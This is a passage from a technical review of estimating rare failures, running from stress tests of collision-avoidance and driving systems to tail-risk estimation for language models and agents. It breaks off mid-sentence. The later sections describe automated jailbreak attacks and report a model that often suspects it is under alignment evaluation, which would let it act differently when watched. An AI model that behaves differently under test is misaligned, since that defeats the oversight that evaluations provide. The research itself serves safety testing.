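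The search can work without access to the simulator's internal state. It can choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds. Other testers replace the search tree with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), which can generalize from one situation to similar ones.

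Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure sets an upper limit on how likely any other failure can be. But the limit applies to each path separately. A thousand other paths, each half as likely as the top one, are together 500 times as likely. The search may also miss the most likely path because, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge, it can settle on one that is only better than its neighbours.

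### Near misses between simulated aircraft

ACAS X is software that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or stay level. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes, counting a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A search algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

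For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model of American radar records. The researchers ran 100 searches of 2,000 runs each, and 18 of them found a near collision. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. Most of the failures had several causes. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. In one of these, a pilot followed an instruction to climb after the aircraft had dropped below the other one, which took it back towards the other aircraft. Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it, or accelerated suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass.

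With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near collision. The most useful finding was a design flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. The software decides separately for each pair which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three received contradictory messages. All three then got the same vertical instruction and kept converging at the same height. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. In another encounter, one aircraft had traffic closing in from above and below, and Lee and colleagues weren't sure that any instruction could have saved it.

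The 18% figure measures how often the searches succeeded, not how likely the system is to fail. Other researchers ran about 6 million random encounters from the same radar-based model through a later version of ACAS X and found a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a thousand times lower. The density that the simulator assigns to an individual failure is not a probability either. For one of the altitude-crossing encounters it was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is a product of densities over many time steps, so it changes with the units of measurement and the length of the encounter. Testers can use it to rank similar encounters of the same length.

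The same search can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the algorithm when one failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 of those situations, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22. Random simulations also favored ACAS X, which reduced near collisions by 17% to 54%, and they are better evidence of which system is safer. The search showed when ACAS X, the newer system, does worse. It warns later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

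### Steering an aircraft by camera

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using one camera image a second. In 400 ordinary simulations, under four kinds of cloud cover, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. The researchers then let the stress-testing search alter the images, and counted a failure when the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centre line.

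Each image had 128 pixels, too many for a tree search to vary independently. Julian and colleagues therefore used a tool that calculates which altered image would turn the rudder furthest, given a limit on how much any pixel can change. The search then only had to choose the limit and the direction of the turn. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027. With changes of 0.028, about 7 steps on the usual scale of 256 levels, it took 26 images to drive the aircraft off course, and with changes of 0.040 it took only 11.

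The study scored the failure with 11 larger changes as more probable than the one with 26 smaller ones. But the runs differ in length, and changing the units could reverse the order. A more serious problem is that the score depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so a pattern calculated to mislead the network counts as no less likely than any other pattern of that size, although skid marks and puddles would seldom produce it. "Most likely failure" therefore means most likely under the tester's own probability model, which here made misleading patterns much more likely than they would be in practice.

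### Failures that repeat or that nobody could avoid

A car travelling at 11.1 metres a second (40 km/h) that brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity needs about 9 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. A search algorithm that controls a pedestrian can always find a collision by sending the pedestrian into the road within that distance, but engineers learn little from such a collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the standard method tends to produce such failures and to repeat them. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, and in all 25 failures the standard method returned, the leading car stopped in good time and a pedestrian then walked into it.

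They tried two changes to the reward. The first gives a larger reward for a failure whose path differs from those already found. To compare two paths, the algorithm divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distance between matching segments. With this reward, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in 4 the leading car braked too little, and in 6 the second car came too close to the first.

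The second change is to count a collision only if the car had first broken one of a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules specify safe distances and how hard each party must brake once the distance becomes unsafe. Under the standard reward, the car had broken no rule in most of the collisions. Under the new one, it had broken a rule in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

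The results of the second change depend on how the rules assign blame. Corso and colleagues assumed a reaction time of zero and warn that such settings affect which failures the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues object to blame rules more generally, because any rule involves subjective judgements, and prefer to estimate how likely an accident is, whoever causes it. The filter is useful for repairing a car's software, since engineers can't control how pedestrians behave. It is less suited to estimating how often people will get hurt, because it leaves out collisions that the car might have prevented by driving more cautiously than the rules require.

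Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, use a different way to keep the search from repeating itself. Once their algorithm has settled on a path, it finds the step where the chosen action is furthest ahead of the next best one and lowers the reward there, which pushes the search towards other paths. It also does some of its search in a crude simulator that needs little computation before moving to one that needs much more. They demonstrated it on a grid of 16 squares, so it's unclear how well it would work in traffic.

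### Estimating the chance of a highway accident

To estimate the probability of an accident, O'Kelly and colleagues needed simulated traffic in which different behaviours occur about as often as they do on real roads. They modelled it on videos of a highway in Emeryville, California. One neural network drove the simulated cars while another was trained to tell its driving from that of real people, and training them against each other improved both. The researchers trained several such drivers and used the variation between them to generate a range of driving styles. The tested car shared a 2-kilometre stretch of road with five of these simulated drivers.

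The safety measure was time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they kept moving as they were. A run counted as dangerous if the shortest time fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. Time to collision provides the graded score that the cross-entropy method needs to shift its sampling towards dangerous runs. In the shifted samples, traffic boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The researchers calculated the time from the centre of the car, which is closer to its sides than to its bumpers, so the most dangerous runs included many sideswipes.

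The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For a car that steered without a camera, 100,000 runs with the method gave a probability of 19.8 in a million for the 0.14-second threshold, with a standard error of 8.9. Plain sampling gave 12.4 in a million with a standard error of 3.1, but used 1.3 million runs. The comparison leaves out the half a million runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to find the sampler, and for this car that preparation probably took more time than it saved. The method did save time for a second car, which steered by camera and was about 15 times slower to simulate, because 20 rounds of 1,000 were enough.

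For the camera car, the method's estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds the method gave 19 in 100,000 and plain sampling gave 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the method rarely samples some of the dangerous situations, which would make its estimates too low.

### Leaving out the uneventful driving

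Five years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported savings about a hundred times greater. Their paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), addresses what they call the curse of rarity. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this as the scarcity of safety-critical events among a vast number of possible situations. An algorithm that learns to provoke crashes gets nearly all its data from moments when no crash was possible, and the random variation in those data obscures the few informative moments.

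Feng and colleagues' solution is to delete the uninformative moments from the training data. A formula estimates whether a crash is possible within about the next second. The training procedure discards every moment when it isn't and joins the rest as if they were consecutive. In one experiment, a neural network controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested one. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 manoeuvres for each car, so each step had about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. The procedure removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

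To estimate a crash rate, the researchers made the traffic much less hostile. The simulated cars drive as recorded drivers do, except at critical moments, when one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability the network has learned. If a real driver would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the simulated car does so once in 10, a run in which it cuts in gets an importance weight of about one thousandth. Because only the probability of that manoeuvre has changed, the weights stay stable despite the many inputs.

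The table compares the number of tests needed with ordinary simulated traffic and with the altered traffic. In each case the target is a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
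| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the two-lane highway, the researchers checked their estimated crash rate against 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The tested car crashed in 0.16 of every million tests, or about 37 times in total. The altered traffic caused crashes 20,000 times as often and, after weighting, gave a matching rate. However, a count of 37 has a standard error of about 16%, so the check would not have revealed an error much smaller than a third. In an earlier version of the training method, the network learned from traffic it controlled itself. The network seemed to be getting better at causing crashes, but this version gave estimates that were too low.

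The last two rows come from tests of a real Lincoln sedan on closed tracks in Michigan. The car physically drove while its software responded to virtual traffic. The savings in these rows are calculated, because nobody could run 25 million track tests for comparison. To reach the stated precision in 156 tests, at least about 25 must have ended in a virtual crash, and the estimated rate of about one in a million is based on those crashes. If the virtual traffic never provoked a certain kind of crash, neither the estimate nor its margin of error would account for it.

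The group has since used the approach for training. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a successor study in *Nature Communications* that trains driving software on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, and they include examples of a car getting out of trouble. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at its test track but gives no before-and-after crash rates, so the remaining risk is unclear.

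### Simulators that generate traffic

A simulator can replay recorded drives, but the recorded drivers can't react when the tested car does something new. A generative simulator uses a learned model to control the other road users, so they can react, and it can create situations that no car has recorded. *TeraSim* (2025), which is open source, combines ordinary traffic with deliberately difficult behaviour. Its developers designed it to discover unknown dangers, estimate how safe a car is, and connect to other simulators and driving software. They plan to let users describe a scene in words and to extend the simulation to whole cities.

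Describing a scene to the generator in words, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, would help testers discover failures but not estimate how often they occur. The generator's own frequencies cannot replace road data either. An event that occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving has about a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 hours of recordings. If a generator trained on those recordings produces the event anyway, its frequency is extrapolated from more ordinary events.

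### From the simulator to the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of testing in ordinary simulated traffic. Whether the crash rate is right for a real road depends on how well that simulated traffic represents real drivers. The track tests are more realistic because the car's brakes, tyres and delays are real, but the traffic still comes from the model. The study varied only the vehicles and the shape of the road and left weather for later work, so the tests give no information about the pedestrian camera in fog.

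Simplifications can bias an estimate in either direction. Lee and colleagues simulated radar without noise and pilots who always obeyed instructions, which makes the collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, look safer than it would be in use. But they also left out the effect of the alerts that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic well before any instruction, so the simulated pilots ran into each other more often than real ones would.

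Traffic models learned from recorded driving have weaknesses that are harder to see. O'Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that their kind of model reproduces human speeds, braking and lane changes, but that evidence comes mostly from ordinary driving, whereas crashes depend on the rare extremes. Their recordings also contain only human drivers, so they show how people respond to one another but not to a driverless car, which may brake earlier or leave gaps that other drivers exploit.

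Errors in a traffic model's probabilities multiply when a crash involves a sequence of manoeuvres. In one crash from Feng and colleagues' simulations, a car ahead cut in, a car behind on the left changed lanes, and a car behind on the right accelerated, which left the tested car surrounded. If the traffic model gives each manoeuvre half its true probability, it makes the whole sequence eight times too rare. The error could be larger if drivers influence one another, for instance if one driver's sudden move prompts the next.

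Reweighting the existing runs shows how much such an error would matter. Suppose 80% of the estimated crash probability comes from runs with one cut-in and 20% from runs with two. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, runs with one cut-in get twice the weight and runs with two get four times the weight, which makes the crash probability 2.4 times as high. A car that had passed its safety target by a factor of ten would still pass, but one that had passed by a factor of two would fail.

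The list of failures depends less on the traffic model than the estimated crash rate does. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search still finds dangerous situations efficiently when the assumed probabilities are wrong, and a tester can stage one of these situations on a track to see whether the real car fails too. Testers cannot check a rate of one crash in a million drives this directly before release. Near misses are common enough to count on real roads, so a tester can compare their frequency with the simulator's. A mismatch would show that the traffic model is wrong, but a match would be weaker evidence that it is right, because two kinds of traffic with the same number of near misses can differ in how many of them end in a crash.

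## Rare failures of language models and AI agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, a developer who sends 10,000 test queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but users who send 100 million queries will see it about 100 times.

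The failure rate in use depends on both the questions people ask and the random sampling of the model's outputs. Most research on rare failures holds one of these fixed and estimates the effect of the other.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Safety testers often send a model each question only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks, to five models trained to refuse them. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at each step. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and another model judged whether each was harmful. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

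| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the judge actually used flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests with Olmo-3-7B. Unless it makes more mistakes on the other models' answers, those mistakes can explain less than a third of the figures for the Llama and Qwen models and up to two thirds of Phi-4's.

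### Estimating a rare output over random inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. They used small models, with one, two or four layers, that always output the token with the highest score, so only the input was random. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code, Spanish text or hexadecimal digits. For each source, they chose 256 tokens with output probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with 4.3 billion runs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

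Their first approach is importance sampling, applied here to the text that goes into the model. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of input x and M(x) is the score that the model gives token t after reading x, the sampler draws inputs in proportion to

P(x) × e^(M(x)/T),

where a smaller T favours high-scoring inputs more strongly. One version adjusts each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a Markov chain, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. This second version did better on the larger models.

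Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one input that produces the output t. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but its probability is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the code as random.

Their second approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding such an input. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its scores. It splits each set of activations into two parts, a and b, chosen to be uncorrelated. It then pairs every a with every b, which gives n² artificial cases, and calculates the share in which t would have the highest score. With 65,536 runs there are 4.3 billion pairs, enough to register a probability of one in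 a billion.

The pairing is correct only if a and b are independent, and they can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose t wins only when both parts are unusually large, but in real inputs one is always small when the other is large. The pairing would then create cases that never occur, and the estimated probability would be too high.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high gives 1.4, so the loss penalises underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. Importance sampling did best by this measure, followed by activation extrapolation and then plain sampling. Because the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would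 not normally know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. They added a method related to subset simulation, which moves through the space of activations in stages. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from token to token. It had the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better than the new method because its errors are mostly overestimates.

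The best method depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. The comparison between methods is least certain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate treated as its true probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. Both studies cover single tokens from tiny models, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or several actions.

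### From a small test to millions of queries

A developer's test set will seldom include the riskiest question that users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky that question will be from the riskiest ones in the test. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They convert it into a score,

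ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows

ln S = aψ + b

once ψ is high enough, with a negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back into a probability.

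In this model, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should show the behaviour about 1 time in 60. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. Starting from one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would change it to about 1 in 360.

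Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before their final training. The queries asked about 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

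The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by several orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled real answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error there was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test left out substances for which at least one of 100 queries already succeeded at least half the time.

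The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be more useful to know than the highest risk of any single query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking longer ones would take millions of queries or more. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the forecasts were not tested on users who ask different questions. The fit relies on ten points, so a type of dangerous question missing from the test does not affect the forecast.

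### Altering the model to see its rare answers

A tester can estimate how often a model shows a rare behaviour in response to a fixed question by sampling answers from a modified copy of the model in which the behaviour is common. Each answer is then weighted by P(answer)/Q(answer), where P is its probability under the original model and Q is its probability under the copy. Both probabilities are products of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so small differences per token compound. If the copy makes each token of a harmful answer 10% less likely than the original does, a 100-token answer gets a weight of about 38,000.

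Angell and colleagues made such copies by adjusting the models' activations, and limited the weights in two ways. They mixed some of the original model's probabilities into every step. With a 10% share, no token can contribute a factor above 10, but the factors from 100 tokens could still multiply to 10¹⁰⁰. So they also had the copy write only the beginning of each answer and the original model finish it. After the switch, P and Q are equal, so only the first few tokens affect the weight.

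The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, it needed 500 answers to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The check on that estimate is weak, because the researchers compared it with 10,000 answers from plain sampling, which would contain one harmful answer on average.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose events whose probability they could calculate accurately, such as a particular token appearing within the next 50 tokens. An ordinary answer almost never contains the token, but the model gives it a small probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears, then averaging the sums over many answers, gives the event's probability. Every answer contributes to the average, so the reference values for the rarest events had errors of only about 1%.

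The method retrains a copy of the model while estimating the event's probability. Each round rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for departing from the original model. The penalty grows when the weights become too uneven. The tests used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, with 50-token answers and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. To get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, the method needed about 1,100 answers, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Including the computing time for training, the saving was about 950-fold.

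The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, it reduced computation at most 11-fold with training included, and plain sampling took less computation for the more common events. The method also worked on Gemma-2, a larger model with 2.6 billion parameters, but the gains were usually smaller. Yang and colleagues warn that the copy may have missed some of the ways the event can happen even when the weights are similar, the same problem as the missed failure regions in driving simulations. Their best results are for events whose probabilities testers can calculate without an altered copy. Whether the method would work as well for an agent that deletes important data, one of their motivating examples, remains untested.

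### Searching through whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, search for rare answers without changing the model. They cut an answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen score. They repeat this with weaker and stronger preferences for extreme values, then combine the samples to estimate how often each value occurs in ordinary use.

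They tried it on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The readability score was

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

which approximates the school grade a reader needs. Plain sampling of 4.2 million stories gave few or no examples in the extreme range, while the search gave many for the same amount of generated text. Some of the hardest "stories" were a name followed by the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the formula counts as one enormously long word. The model considered such text fairly probable once it had started repeating itself. This is a useful discovery about the model, but it also shows that the score didn't measure quite what the researchers had in mind.

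When they doubled the length of the search, some estimates in the extreme range changed by nearly 100%, so they consider those estimates probably correct only to the order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of search on their token events, with slightly more computing time than their own method used. The search worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

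Subset simulation needs a graded score, and "harmful" has no obvious one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model. They measure how near each text's embedding lies to those of known failures and run subset simulation on that distance. A text can be near the known failures without being one, so they correct the result:

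P(failure) = P(near) × (share of near texts that are failures) / (share of failures that are near).

If 1 text in 1,000 is near, 80% of near texts are failures, and 75% of failures are near, the estimated failure rate is about 1.07 in 1,000.

The researchers applied this method to attempts by an automated attacker to get Llama-3.1-8B to break its safety rules. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the close match is only weak evidence that the true error was small. When the researchers switched to another kind of attack but kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9%, but this requires labelled examples of the new attack.

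The event was rare mainly because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users are hostile. The attacks themselves succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which a few hundred attempts can measure. They then multiplied that rate by an assumed share of hostile users, such as 1 in 1,000. An error in that share changes the final rate in proportion, however good the simulation is. They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the search's estimate is at most 20 times the probability it targets, but the estimate could be too low by any amount.

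### Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant detail

People phrase the same question in many ways. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to get round the model's rules, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A risk estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about another. Suppose 99% of the ways to phrase a request carry a risk of one in a million and 1% carry a risk of one in 1,000. The average risk is about 11 in a million, and over 90% of it comes from the riskier 1%, which a tester who tries ten wordings at random will probably miss.

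Small changes to a message also affect ordinary accuracy. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, for instance by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic wording. The models' treatment advice became less accurate and shifted towards telling patients to manage at home. An average over all patients could hide this problem, because people who write in a hurry or in a second language send more of the messages that the models handle badly. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own system.

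To measure how altered text affects a model, testers need to run the unaltered message more than once and compare those answers with the answer to the altered version. If a model changes its advice on 5% of messages when asked the same thing twice, and on 8% after the tester adds typing errors, the typing errors account for about 3 percentage points. Testers also need to compare individual answers, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the total score. A model that falls from 900 correct answers in 1,000 to 890 may have got 10 more wrong, or it may have got 60 wrong that were right before and 50 right that were wrong before. In the second case, many more patients are affected than the drop of 10 would indicate.

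Random typing errors can also change the correct answer. Turning "15 mg" into "51 mg" changes the dose, and deleting "not" can make an absent symptom read as present. An added sentence about a neighbour's illness is irrelevant to a broken wrist but may matter for a fever. Someone therefore has to check whether the correct advice is still the same, at least in cases where the model's answer changed.

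### Agents whose tools fail

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a database. Testers use fault injection to see how an agent copes when a tool breaks. A program between the agent and its tools sometimes returns an error, old data or nothing instead of the real result. Old data is harder to detect than an error because it looks normal. An agent that uses yesterday's list to book the last seat on a flight can only discover that the list is out of date by checking again.

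Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, repeatedly gave three small open models the same tool task and made the tool fail at random, at eight rates from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. No failures occurred in any of the 90 test conditions at the three lowest rates. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the lowest rate requires about 30,000 calls per condition, so Mao reran those conditions with a failure built in.

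The study measured how the models explained a failure, not whether they completed the task. When a model had to explain each failure immediately, its explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 1 call in 20 failed, and averaged between 17 and 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. The models differed in whether they recognised the same failure as unusual. Word counts are weak evidence of reliability, since a model can give a long explanation and still take the wrong action.

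Forcing the error, as Mao did, is also the efficient way to estimate how often an agent will mishandle one in use. If an agent mishandles 20 of 200 forced errors, and the real tool fails once in 10,000 calls, about one call in 100,000 will end in a mishandled error. This assumes that the agent reacts to a forced error as it would to a real one after thousands of normal results. Mao's set-up could not fully test this assumption, because it kept only part of the history in the model's context and summarised the rest.

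Faults that are rare in a single tool call become common over a long task. If 1 call in 100 fails, a task with 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one failure. An agent that mishandles a tenth of these failures will go wrong in about 5% of such tasks. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a real outage can break every call for an hour and affect every agent that uses the tool.

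Running each task several times shows whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on particular ones. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. Both would score about 90% if each task were run once. If testers run each task eight times and count only the tasks that succeed every time, the first agent scores about 43% and the second 90%. Retrying after a failure would help the first agent but not the second. When testers deliberately introduce faults, they also need to repeat the same fault at the same step, or they may mistake the effects of different faults for variation between runs.

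### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a camera on a test track, a language model may work out that a scenario is artificial and act differently because of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

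Suppose the model fails at rate u when it suspects a test and at rate v when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured failure rate is 0.96u + 0.04v. If the model never fails when it suspects a test, u is zero and v is 25 times the measured rate. Users whose requests never raise that suspicion would see failures at rate v.

A test with no failures also becomes much weaker evidence. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3%. But only about 40 of those runs were free of suspicion, and if only those count, the rate could be as high as 7.5%.

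The 96% figure doesn't show that u and v differ, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. It might also behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Testers can compare runs with and without suspicion, but the two groups may differ in other ways, since the least realistic scenarios may also be the most tempting. Changing only the realism of a scenario gives a better comparison. Some models may also suspect a test without writing it down, which would make the count of suspicious runs too low.

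Importance sampling and tail forecasts estimate how the model behaves on the tester's questions. If the model behaves differently in use, more samples make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, which would also make the questions look more natural. This is harder for agents, because replaying an old request means simulating the files, websites and people that the agent dealt with.

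Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the model could receive in use. The estimate would cover inputs that the model treats as real, even if the tester can't produce one. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident on a nonsensical input. The method would also have to detect the behaviour without finding an example of it, which importance sampling cannot do. Activation extrapolation could do so in principle, but so far it has worked only for single tokens in models of up to four layers.

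## Experiments that train on noise and rare cases

After testers find that the pedestrian camera fails in fog, the developer can add their foggy photographs to the training data. The retrained camera will usually do better in the same simulated fog, but it may or may not improve in fog simulated by another program, with a dirty lens, or in other conditions missing from the added photographs. Researchers can measure how far the improvement extends by comparing two copies of a model trained on data that differ only in the added examples.

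### Ways of altering the training images

The simplest procedure is to add noise to the training data. Bishop showed that training with Gaussian noise acts like a penalty on models whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel value by 1 + x, where x is normally distributed with mean zero, so it changes bright areas more than dark ones. Developers usually draw new noise each time an image is used in training.

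AugMix produces more varied changes by combining simple edits, such as rotating a picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colours:

1. Apply a few randomly chosen edits to the picture, one after another. This is a chain.
2. Make other chains from the same original, usually three in all.
3. Average the results with random weights and blend in some of the original.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered picture.

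The model learns the correct answer from the original picture. A consistency loss then penalises it for giving different predictions for the original and the two altered versions. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three sets of predicted probabilities and m is their average, the penalty is

H(m) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + H(p₃)]/3,

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the model gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 in the original and 0.6 and 0.3 in the altered versions, the penalty is about 0.14. If it gives 0.6 all three times, the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero when all three predictions are wrong in the same way, so training still needs the ordinary error on the original.

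DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, passes each picture through a second neural network that normally reproduces it, such as an image compressor. The procedure disturbs this network while it runs, for instance by setting some of its internal numbers to zero or reversing their signs, so the picture comes out distorted but recognisable. The researchers made one distorted copy of the training set with each of two networks and trained on both copies and the originals. Networks with random, untrained weights also produced useful distortions.

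Adversarial training repeats the worst-case search during training. It looks for model weights w that

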